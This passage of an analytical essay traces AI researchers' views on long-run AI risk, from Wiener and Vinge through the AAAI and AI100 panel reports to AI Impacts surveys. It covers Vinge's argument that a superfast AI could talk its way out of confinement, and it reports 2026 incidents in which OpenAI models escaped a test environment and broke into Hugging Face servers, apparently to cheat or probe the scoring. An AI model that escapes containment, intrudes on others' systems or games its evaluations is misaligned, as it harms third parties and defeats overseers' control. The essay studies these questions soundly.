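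Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for a grant-making foundation, reports the results of Michie's survey. Michie asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, and 27% of respondents said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years, which meant after 2022. He also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered thought the risk was negligible, most of the others thought it was substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

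Those answers suggest that the field had heard of the problem, but they are only opinions, and nobody asked the respondents how confident they were. Muehlhauser knows of no other survey asking experts when human-level AI would arrive until 2005, 33 years later. He also found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973, in part because earlier predictions had failed.

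### Four writers from 1976 to 1993

Joseph Weizenbaum, a professor of computer science at MIT, was more interested in what people ought to let machines do than in what machines could do. He had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions, and was alarmed that users confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he granted that he could set no limit to how intelligent a machine might become. But he thought its intelligence would always be alien to human concerns, because it would not have lived a human life. He therefore argued that people should never hand over certain jobs, such as a judge's, however well a machine did them.

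John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed Weizenbaum's book under the title "An Unreasonable Book" and called it "moralistic and incoherent". Some of this was irritation, but he had one serious objection, which was that vehement but vague moralising gives an opening to anyone in authority who wants to decide which research to forbid. The newsletter of the computing society's AI group printed the review with Weizenbaum's response. Decades later Wilks, who has little patience with people who write about AI's dangers from outside the field, gave Weizenbaum some credit because, although he warned of his own program, "at least he built it first".

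Ray Solomonoff attended the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College where AI began as a field, and later worked from his own small research company. His paper *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985) tried to put Good's intelligence explosion into equations. He treated the computer science community as a quantity of problem-solving ability, and assumed that the larger it is, the faster computing gets cheaper. In his model, while all the researchers are human, the community's size hardly changes and computing power per dollar grows exponentially. Once machines can do the same work, cheaper computing adds more researchers, who bring the price down faster.

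In a simplified form of Solomonoff's model, *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys. When machines do nearly all the research, the growth rate of *x* is proportional to *x*, so d*x*/d*t* = *kx*². The solution is *x* = 1/(*k*(*T* − *t*)), which becomes infinite at the finite date *T*. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and all of them together take four years. Solomonoff called the date the "infinity point" and cautioned that an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped being valid. The model assumes that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, however hard the remaining problems are. He published it in *Human Systems Management*, a journal few AI researchers would have had reason to read.

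Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, looked forward to much of what Wiener had feared. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated the computing power of the brain by scaling up from the retina, and predicted from the falling price of hardware that desktop machines would match it by about 2030. As lukeprog quotes him, he accepted that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" but wanted to build them anyway. He argued that a virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun would wipe us out sooner or later, and that a bigger and more competent culture would have a better chance of surviving. This argument shifts from the threat to people to the survival of a culture that, on Moravec's own account, might no longer include any people.

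The mathematician Roger Penrose, reviewing the book for the *New York Review of Books*, denied that computation could produce understanding at all and did not address this weakness. As with Turing, the critic rejected the premise and so did not have to discuss the consequences.

Vernor Vinge is hard to place in a comparison between computing and fiction because he worked in both. He taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, and in 1992 he published *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a novel about superhuman minds. In March 1993 he presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He quoted Good's paragraph and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences.

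Vinge argued that nobody could keep such a machine locked up, using a thought experiment that lukeprog quotes. In it, you are confined to your house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than you do, so a year of your thinking takes about half a minute of their time. Vinge thought that within a few years, by your own clock, you would come up with "helpful advice" that would also set you free. The jailers could refuse to take any advice, but then they would have no reason to keep the machine running. Wiener had made the same point about unequal speeds with the example of a bottle factory.

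Vinge also described a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines, a supercomputer company, on how to build a machine that thinks. By his account, the participants generally agreed that a mind need not be biological. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, though a minority thought neurons were far more powerful than Moravec assumed. Engineers were evidently willing to discuss the matter among themselves. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, also discussed it in print, but one of his clearest warnings about machines that carry out wishes too literally appeared in the afterword to a 1984 edition of *True Names*, a novella by Vinge.

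### The arguments of 2000

Douglas Hofstadter, a professor of cognitive science and computer science at Indiana University, was disturbed by two 1999 books, one by Moravec and one by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, that predicted machines would overtake people within the coming century. On 1 April 2000 he held a public symposium at Stanford called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Moravec and Kurzweil took part, along with John Holland and John Koza, academics who specialised in programs that evolve. In the announcement, Hofstadter assured readers that the books were "not the works of crackpots", even though their scenarios read like science fiction. The reassurance suggests that he expected many of his colleagues to think otherwise.

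Another speaker was Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, whose essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" had just appeared in *Wired*. Joy argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology, unlike nuclear weapons, may be able to copy themselves and may require only knowledge to make, without rare materials or enormous factories. A small group could then cause a catastrophe. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work.

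Within weeks, John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid of Berkeley published *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. They accused Joy of tunnel vision for projecting changes in technology while treating society as fixed, when in practice each shapes the other. Their example was genetically modified food, which companies had promised would spread everywhere before they ran into public opposition. They also argued that nanotechnology was still mostly at the design stage and that robots lacked the social abilities people rely on.

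This argument works well against a forecast that a technology will spread throughout the world, but less well against Joy's fear of a small group, which doesn't need public acceptance. But Joy's remedy depends on a kind of restraint by scientists and governments that he otherwise left out of his account. The exchange was quick and each side understood the other, but it took place between company scientists in magazines.

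In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a retired Stanford professor and former president of the AI society, published *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* in the society's *AI Magazine*. The title mimics the response he expected from his field, but he wanted readers to take the goal seriously. He argued that real human-level AI would mean machines could do most paid work, so researchers should measure progress by the share of jobs a machine could do acceptably. He wanted them to build a general system with modest built-in abilities and teach it the jobs, as employers teach people, rather than automate each job separately. Nilsson had already written about the consequences for wages and employment in the same magazine in 1984.

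### Scattered works or an overlooked tradition?

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that discussion of the singularity had taken place mainly in internet forums, popular books and media, and workshops held by the independent Singularity Institute. He suspected that the idea's speculative flavour had put academics off. Two of the four exceptions he listed, Moravec and Hofstadter, worked in computing. His description fits the decade before he wrote better than it fits 1960 or 1973, when the discussion took place in *Science* and *Nature* and at the field's international conference.

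| Author | Post at the time | Where the work appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | University of Manchester, computing | BBC radio |
| Wiener, 1960 | MIT, mathematics | *Science* |
| Michie, 1973 | University of Edinburgh, machine intelligence | *Nature* |
| Firschein and colleagues, 1973 | Lockheed and Stanford Research Institute | AI conference |
| Weizenbaum, 1976 | MIT, computer science | Book for general readers |
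| Solomonoff, 1985 | Own company | Management journal |
| Moravec, 1988 | Carnegie Mellon, robotics | Book for general readers |
| Vinge, 1993 | San Diego State, mathematics and computing | NASA symposium |
| Hofstadter, 2000 | Indiana University, computing and cognitive science | Public symposium |
| Joy, 2000 | Sun Microsystems | *Wired* |
| Nilsson, 2005 | Stanford, computer science (retired) | *AI Magazine* |

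Seven of the eleven had university posts in computing, and of those seven, only Nilsson published this work in one of the field's own venues. The sample is of well-known works, not a random one, and counting Good's 1965 paper and LaChat's 1986 article would add two works from computing publications. Still, a search of only the field's journals and conference proceedings will miss most of what computer scientists wrote about the long run. Readers who look only at famous names will overestimate how much of that writing the field had refereed.

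The field had venues for such work. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) notes that the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society, has had a special interest group on computers and society since 1969, with its own periodical. In West Germany, the state funded an institute under the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker to study life in a scientific and technical world. These examples show that editors and funders were open to questions about where technology might lead, although neither was a programme on machines that surpass people.

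This work lacks the follow-up expected of a research programme. Nobody repeated Michie's poll after ten years or examined how Solomonoff's equation behaves when problems get harder. In a large collection of individual AI forecasts, Muehlhauser found that about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The collection includes hardly any forecasts from ordinary AI researchers of the 1970s and 1980s.

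But some of the writers did build on one another, though not enough to form a tradition. Vinge drew on Good and Moravec, Hofstadter organised his symposium around Moravec and Kurzweil, and Joy responded to the same two. Wiener was overlooked. The timeline by lukeprog, which doesn't claim to be complete, has three entries for Good among its thirteen and none for Wiener, even though its readers cared about the very problem he had written about. A later post on the same forum, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, expresses surprise at how much of the forum's discussion was already in his 1960 article.

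Later researchers may have lost little by not reading the early works. When a commenter doubted that the timeline had been worth the effort, lukeprog replied that he had hoped to find a good idea he had not met elsewhere, but had found none. Either later writers had rediscovered everything of value, or the early works stated the problem and offered little that anyone could build on. The off switch is an example of the second possibility. Turing and Good stated the problem, and the simplest version of the 2016 off-switch model went further using only expected-value arithmetic that was available to both men.

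## What have the field's own official studies said about the long run?

Between 2009 and 2026, AI researchers produced six studies that come close to being statements by the field as a whole. Two came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main learned society, and three from a century-long programme at Stanford University. The sixth was a plan for American research funding. Each group had to agree on one text, so the reports tend to leave out anything some members would have refused to sign. Their positions therefore change slowly, and a change from one report to the next is harder to dismiss as one person's enthusiasm.

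### The verdict of 2009

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of AAAI, set up the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008. Public excitement about the singularity was part of the background, and Horvitz told John Markoff of *The New York Times* in July 2009 that the idea was resonating with people in some of the same ways as the Rapture. He chaired the panel with Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist. Its roughly two dozen members were nearly all prominent AI researchers, including Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng. Neither Vinge nor Moravec, who had both predicted that machines would overtake people, took part.

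The members worked in three groups, one on long-run fears and the question of control, one on nearer-term disruption, and one on ethics and law. In February 2009 they met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on limits to genetic engineering in 1975, but the AI researchers did not agree on any limits for their own field. In an interim report that August, the chairs described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The group on long-run fears suggested explaining to the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable.

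The interim report did not give those reasons. The panel may have doubted that gains in design ability would keep pace with gains in intelligence, or that anyone would build a human-level machine. Checking these two objections would require different evidence. Some members also asked for research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish its possible forms. That request was sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with advice to tell the public that an intelligence explosion was unlikely.

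In the panel's defence, it met for only two days, and people who make an extraordinary claim should define it themselves. The members also agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would help prevent surprises. Much of the AI safety research since then fits that description.

The panel did better on the near term. Markoff reported that members had worried about what criminals could do with a speech synthesiser that passed for a human being. The Argentine news site Infobae, summarising Stanford's 2026 report, describes fraudsters using cloned voices in this way. It also reports that, according to the FBI, Americans lost nearly $21 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, and that the Stanford panel attributes much of the rise to AI. Speech synthesis already existed in 2009, so the members only had to imagine criminals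 using a better version, whereas judging an intelligence explosion required them to say how research would change once machines did it.

### From one panel to a hundred-year study

According to the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), Horvitz proposed the century-long programme because he found the 2009 panel's questions too large for a single study. Stanford accepted his proposal in 2014. A standing committee with rotating members frames the questions and recruits a new study panel every five years to answer them.

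Horvitz's founding memo of 2014 listed 18 topics, including loss of control of AI systems. He asked whether a superintelligence could threaten humanity, how that might happen, and what people could do in advance to make it less likely. Five years earlier he had co-chaired the AAAI panel that told the public not to worry, but he now treated the question as open.

The first AI100 panel said little about the long run. The standing committee, which Grosz chaired, had asked for a report on how AI would affect a typical North American city by 2030. Peter Stone of the University of Texas led the 17-member panel, which covered eight subjects, including transport, health care, policing and entertainment. In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and thought it unlikely that anyone would soon build machines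 with long-term goals of their own.

The panel began a hundred-year study by looking about 14 years ahead, so "imminent" was a fair word to use. But the members also wrote that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". The claim that such robots are probably impossible extends far beyond those 14 years, and the panel offered it as a correction to the movies, without an argument.

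For the second report, the standing committee introduced 12 questions that later panels would also answer. The questions cover the prospects for more general AI, the most pressing dangers, and the proper roles of universities and industry, among other topics. Michael Littman of Brown University chaired another panel of 17, which published *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* in September 2021. The panel thought the field was still far from fully general AI. They wrote that losing meaningful control of AI systems becomes more worrying as the systems grow more capable and society relies on them more. They pointed to new research on machines that do not depend on a fixed and easily misstated objective, the idea behind the off-switch model. They considered other dangers more pressing at the time, such as surveillance, discrimination and disinformation.

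The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026 and runs to 127 pages. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, chaired the 12-member panel. The panel answered the twelve standing questions and added two "deep dives", according to *AI100* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Wooldridge at Stanford HAI, which administers the programme.

| | 2016 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
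| Chair and size | Stone, 17 members | Littman, 17 members | Wooldridge, 12 members |
| Task | AI in a North American city by 2030 | Twelve standing questions and two others | The same twelve questions and two deep dives |
| More general AI | Superhuman robots not in sight and probably impossible | Fully general AI still far off | General-purpose tools now in everyday use |
| Loss of control | No imminent threat to humankind | A growing concern as systems become more capable | Risks once seen as science fiction now emerging |
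| Timing | Machines with their own long-term goals unlikely soon | No date | No date in the main findings; expect five more years of surprises if the pace holds |

Only the reports in the last two columns answer the same questions, so the change between 2016 and 2021 comes partly from what the standing committee asked. The 2016 panel was told to describe city life in 2030, so it was likely to say little about losing control of AI. The 2021 panel had to decide whether to include that risk because it was told to list the most pressing dangers.

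### Which risks stopped being science fiction?

*AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the 12 main findings of the 2026 report. The tenth is that risks "once seen as pure science fiction" are now emerging and that existing ethical concerns need more attention than ever. None of the 12 mentions superintelligence or an intelligence explosion.

Infobae connects the tenth finding to two events in 2026. In April, Anthropic held back the public release of a model called Claude Mythos Preview because the model had found security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to do this, but the panel points out that OpenAI was testing their hacking ability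 with the usual safeguards off.

Infobae writes that the models were trying to cheat on the test. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated in August and gave a slightly different explanation, that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the scoring worked. On either explanation, the models pursued a task people had given them in a way nobody intended. The break-in arguably fits what Samuel called "subsidiary intentions", yet it still reached another company's servers.

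This is real evidence about loss of control, which the panels of 2009, 2016 and 2021 did not have. It is limited, because OpenAI noticed, contained the models and reported what had happened, while Wiener's complaint was about machines whose operators notice too late. It also has little bearing on whether machines that design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. Someone who doubted both dangers in 2009 could now change their mind about loss of control and still doubt that an explosion would happen.

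The panel also describes military uses of AI that were once hypothetical. It calls military AI a transformative force in active conflicts and, according to Infobae, claims that weapons have already carried out lethal attacks on targets no person chose.

Wooldridge's history of AI, *The Road to Conscious Machines* (2020), treats the singularity and robot takeovers as implausible in a chapter called "How We Imagine Things Might Go Wrong". The next chapter, "How Things Might Actually Go Wrong", covers unemployment, biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and fake news. Much of the 2026 report could have gone into that second chapter, since its findings on weapons, jobs and fake video describe dangers he already took seriously, now on a larger scale. The Hugging Face break-in is new because a program that leaves its enclosure and attacks a stranger's computers belongs with the things he said people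 imagine.

The panels' attitude to the public has changed too. The 2009 panel wanted to reassure people about the long run. The 2026 panel complains that the public has had little say in how companies develop and deploy AI, and wants AI's direction to be decided collectively.

### Few people predicted it

The 2026 panel's last finding is that even five years ago, few people predicted where AI would be now. Wooldridge goes further. He is quoted in SVVN's *Báo cáo của Đại học Stanford*, a Vietnamese news story, as saying that nobody foresaw the success of large language models or how fast they would spread. According to SVVN, the 2021 panel doubted that AI would acquire common-sense reasoning. The 2026 panel also admits that the 2021 panel did not foresee ChatGPT, which OpenAI released only 14 months after the 2021 report.

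In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured how well a language model predicts the next piece of a text, using a score called the loss, which is lower for better predictions. As long as data and computing power were not the bottleneck, the loss fell smoothly as the model grew, in proportion to *N*^(−0.076), where *N* is roughly the number of adjustable values in the model. Making the model ten times larger cuts the loss by about 16%, and making it a hundred times larger cuts it by about 30%. OpenAI acted on results like these and built GPT-3 the same year.

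The 2021 panel discussed large language models, and it didn't quite ignore the evidence on scaling, because the curve gives only an average score. In 2020, someone could have predicted the loss of a much larger model without being able to say whether it would explain a joke or write a working program. Lower loss might not have brought common sense. But the curve did show that progress was not about to stop by itself, and the people who took it most seriously were mainly in companies. In its announcement, Stanford HAI asks why "the field's own insiders" underestimated how far scaling would go, and part of the answer is that some of them no longer worked in universities.

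According to Constantin's (2026) summary in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel now thinks that high-quality data is running short, computing power for the largest models costs too much, and the next advances will come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Infobae reports the panel's figures for the cost of a leading model as about $5 million in 2021 and $500 million in 2026. Another hundredfold increase would bring it to $50 billion, which helps explain why the panel expects a limit to scaling. This argument is stronger than general doubt about language models because it is based on specific constraints. Still, the panel has just explained how its predecessors underestimated scaling, so it should put a wide margin on its own estimate. The members seem to know this, as they write, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it."

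### Planning research with and without AGI

The official studies that plan research show a similar change. In 2018 and 2019 the Computing Community Consortium, which the US National Science Foundation funds to set out long-term research goals, held three workshops with AAAI's support. Selman and Yolanda Gil, of the University of Southern California, led the work and published *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* in August 2019. Its three research priorities are integrated intelligence, meaningful interaction and self-aware learning. "Self-aware" means that a system can recognise the limits of what it knows, not that it is conscious. The roadmap recommends national research centres, shared data and computing facilities, and more training.

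The roadmap covers twenty years, to 2039, nine years beyond the horizon of the first AI100 report. It discusses trust and robust learning, but none of its three priorities covers machines that surpass people or the control of a system more capable than its operators. Selman cannot have overlooked the subject, since he had chaired the 2009 panel on it. A more likely explanation is that the roadmap had to persuade officials and legislators to pay for a programme, and a passage on what might happen if machines surpassed people would not have helped.

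Gil and Selman were both among the 25 researchers who produced the March 2025 report of AAAI's Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research. Francesca Rossi of IBM, then AAAI's president, commissioned and chaired the panel, and asked its members how AI research was changing and where it should go. The other members included Horvitz, Stone, Wooldridge, Stuart Russell and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and longstanding critic of inflated claims for AI. One of the report's 17 chapters is about AGI. In it, the panel observes that researchers have no formal definition of AGI and no agreed test for it.

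The panel also surveyed the AI community and received 475 responses, 67% of them from academia and 53% from North America. On AGI, it found that:

- 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it
- 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly
- 70% opposed halting AGI research until there is a way to control such systems fully
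- 82% thought that AGI should be publicly owned if private companies develop it

The first result attracted the most attention and is easy to overinterpret. The question was whether scaling up current approaches would be enough to produce AGI, so a respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI within ten years from a new method. Respondents may also have disagreed about what counts as a current approach. By 2025 companies were training models by trial and error to reason at length before answering, which some researchers would call scaling and others a new method.

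The answer about a halt is also ambiguous, because "fully" sets a standard that hardly any technology meets. A person could oppose the halt because they think AGI is remote, because they think partial control would be enough, or because they expect other countries to carry on. The respondents also chose whether to take part. With a random sample of 475, the margin of error on the 76% would be about four percentage points, but that margin doesn't account for how the people who ignored the invitation would have answered. The survey is good evidence that a large group of researchers doubted the companies' route to AGI, but weaker evidence of what proportion of the whole field did.

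The survey shows more clearly which questions had become respectable. In 2009, a AAAI panel suggested telling the public that a loss of control was unlikely. In 2025, another AAAI panel asked its community whether to stop the research until control was possible, and 30% of respondents did not reject the idea.

### New evidence or new people?

AI100 replaces almost all of its panel members for each report, although it calls itself a longitudinal study. Five of the 17 members in 2016 had been on the 2009 AAAI panel. Only one of the 2016 members, the roboticist Julie Shah, returned in 2021. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, served in both 2021 and 2026. In statistical terms, this is a repeated cross-section, which can show that the answers changed but not whether anyone changed their mind. The samples are also very small, and the standing committee chooses them.

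Membership clearly affects what goes into the reports. The 2021 panel had more lawyers, philosophers and social scientists than the first. One was Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who had written about aligning AI with human interests with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead researcher on the off-switch model. The 2026 panel included Iyad Rahwan, whom the Max Planck Society interviewed about the findings in *AI has become a major force shaping our world*. The report includes an experiment he helped run, in which, according to Infobae, people could hand a task to an AI and give it a general goal, such as making more money. The proportion who acted honestly fell from 95% to as little as 12%. Sara Hooker, another member, has argued in an essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, for much the same view of scaling that the panel adopted.

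A finding may appear in the 2026 report but not in the 2021 one because someone on the later panel had worked on it. This isn't improper, since committees recruit experts for what they know.

The change in membership does not easily explain the sentence about science fiction, though. If the standing committee had replaced sceptics with people who were already alarmed, we would expect its leaders to be among the alarmed. But Wooldridge had put robot takeovers in his chapter on imaginary dangers, and Walsh had published *The Singularity May Never Be Near* in AAAI's magazine in 2017, arguing among other things that a dog that thought faster would still not play chess. The other members' known views varied; Peter Norvig, for example, had co-written an essay in 2023 claiming that AGI had already arrived. A panel with these leaders had little reason to announce that science fiction was coming true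 unless something had happened in the meantime.

In the earlier shift, between 2016 and 2021, the panels went from "no cause for concern" to a concern that grows with capability, though no AI system had broken out of containment in those years. The question had changed, as had most of the members and the literature, which by 2021 included technical papers on control that a panel could cite. These are reasonable grounds for taking a subject more seriously, but they are not new evidence that the danger is real. When the panels' position changed again between 2021 and 2026, the questions were the same and a sceptic had returned, but there were now incidents that anyone could look up. If those incidents are the reason for the change, the 2026 panel took up the risk after it had appeared, which is less than Horvitz had hoped for from a study designed to look a century ahead.

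AI100 could find out how much of the change is due to new panel members. Before each new panel starts work, the standing committee could send the twelve questions to everyone on the previous panel and publish their answers. The 2021 members have already written down what they thought before ChatGPT.

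## How large is the gap when it is measured?

The AAAI and AI100 panels were small and hand-picked. Surveys reach hundreds or thousands of researchers, so they give a better picture of what the field believes. Measuring the gap also requires comparing those beliefs with what researchers publish.

### Four surveys with the same questions

For decades nobody repeated Donald Michie's 1972 poll. Since 2016 AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers much the same questions four times. It emails people who have published in leading venues and asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and to judge whether such machines are feasible, not whether anyone would adopt them.

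In 2016, AI Impacts contacted 1,634 machine learning researchers, and 352 answered. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, report that the combined forecast gave AI a 10% chance of outperforming humans at all tasks within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. Respondents from Asia expected this in 30 years, and North Americans in 74. AI Impacts also asked respondents to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability for the worst outcome, "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)", was 5%.

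AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five conferences or in one journal. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but that cannot be correct because the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

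| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance that machines do every task better | 50% chance that all occupations can be automated | Median chance of an outcome as bad as extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 22% | 2061 | 2138 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

Over eight years, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years to 18. The biggest drop came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between them. AI Impacts also recruited from six venues in 2023, up from two, so a different mix of people may account for some of the drop.

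The 10% in the last row comes from a more direct question that AI Impacts added after 2016. It asks for the probability that AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This covers more than extinction, so a respondent who expected the future in "With Folded Hands", where people are safe but not free, could reasonably include that outcome. The median answer was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. The 2024 mean was higher, at 18.3%, because some people gave very large numbers. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

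*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the preprint on the 2023 survey, reports that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should develop. In 2024, AI Impacts asked them which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. A faster pace and a slower one each got 34%, and the current pace got 29%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted after the incidents of 2026, but the two surveys' questions differ too much to tell.

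### How the wording moves the dates

The table's two date columns are inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later in 2023 and 56 years later in 2024. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the difference is so large. Perhaps people asked about "every task" think of software in general, while people asked about occupations think of a surgeon or a plumber.

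The form of the question also affects the answers. AI Impacts asks half the respondents for the years in which the probability will reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asks the other half how likely the machines are within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2016 the first group's median answer was that the probability would reach 50% in 40 years, but the second group's median probability for 40 years was 30%.

AI Impacts fits a smooth curve of probability over time to each person's three answers, then averages the curves. If one researcher gives the machines a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives them 10%, the average curve reaches 50% in 2040, though neither researcher would pick that year as their own 50% date. Reporting a single year therefore hides most of the disagreement. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the questions on tasks and occupations and recommends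 reporting instead that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

The extinction figures have a similar fault. AI Impacts points out in its *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the method, that every respondent who finished the survey answered two questions about such outcomes, and that of the four versions used in 2023, three had medians of 5% and the fourth 10%. The fourth asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. That is one way for the broader event to happen, so it cannot be more probable than the broader event. Naming a mechanism seems to have made the danger easier to imagine, in line with Yudkowsky's warning that a detailed story feels more likely than a vague one.

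These dates and probabilities are not very reliable as precise figures, but comparisons over time are more reliable because the wording of the questions stays the same. The date for tasks has moved earlier in every survey. The date for occupations moved later by 26 years between 2016 and 2022 and has since moved earlier by 66 years.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

About nine in ten of the people AI Impacts wrote to in 2024 did not reply. Of the 1,489 who answered an extinction question, about 760 gave a probability of at least 10%. Those 760 are under 4% of the people contacted, so the survey alone cannot rule out that nearly everyone else thinks the risk is tiny.

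A more realistic worry is that concerned researchers are more willing to take part. If people who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as others, their true share of the field would be about 34% instead of 51%. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 26%. A slight bias would therefore be enough to turn the narrow majority into a minority, but only a very strong one would mean that this group was a fringe.

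In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked for bias in who took part and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the groups they could compare, but less so about opinion, because nobody knows the opinions of people who did not answer.

Self-selection can have a very large effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who came to a talk at Harvard answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. The wording differed slightly and more than two years had passed, but self-selection probably explains much of the gap, since the attendees had chosen to spend an evening on the subject.

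The bias could also affect the dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The AI Impacts sample probably underrepresents the leading companies, which now publish less in the venues it draws on. That makes it a poorer guide to opinion across the industry, but it helps here because the question is about universities. The two groups do seem to differ. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers.

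### What worries them most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and makes them give numerical predictions. In their own survey, conducted in June and July 2024, they asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

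The survey invitation went to 99,516 people who had recently posted papers on AI. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts the 7,595 who started the survey. Only 5,318 (5.3%) finished, and the analysis covers 4,260, of whom 77% worked in universities or research organisations. Researchers read 3,718 written answers and sorted them into categories, assigning up to three to each. The largest category was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk appeared in 3.4% of answers, or those of about 126 people.

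O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets in the media and in policy. But the figure for existential risk depends partly on how they categorized the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), general safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Their example of a "safety" answer is that AGI is approaching and people are not ready for it. Adding these categories to existential risk gives 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one. Merging other categories would also change their ranking, since nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned some form of malicious, mistaken, excessive or uncritical use.

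An open-ended question that asks researchers to name one worry also measures which risk they put first, not how likely they think each risk is. Few homeowners would name fire as their main worry about the house, but most buy insurance. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still answer "fake news", because fake news is already a problem.

The 2024 AI Impacts survey produced much the same ranking. Portfolio reports that 83% of respondents thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. The two surveys agree more than their summaries suggest. Most researchers do not put long-run dangers first, but a large minority, perhaps half, do not think them negligible.

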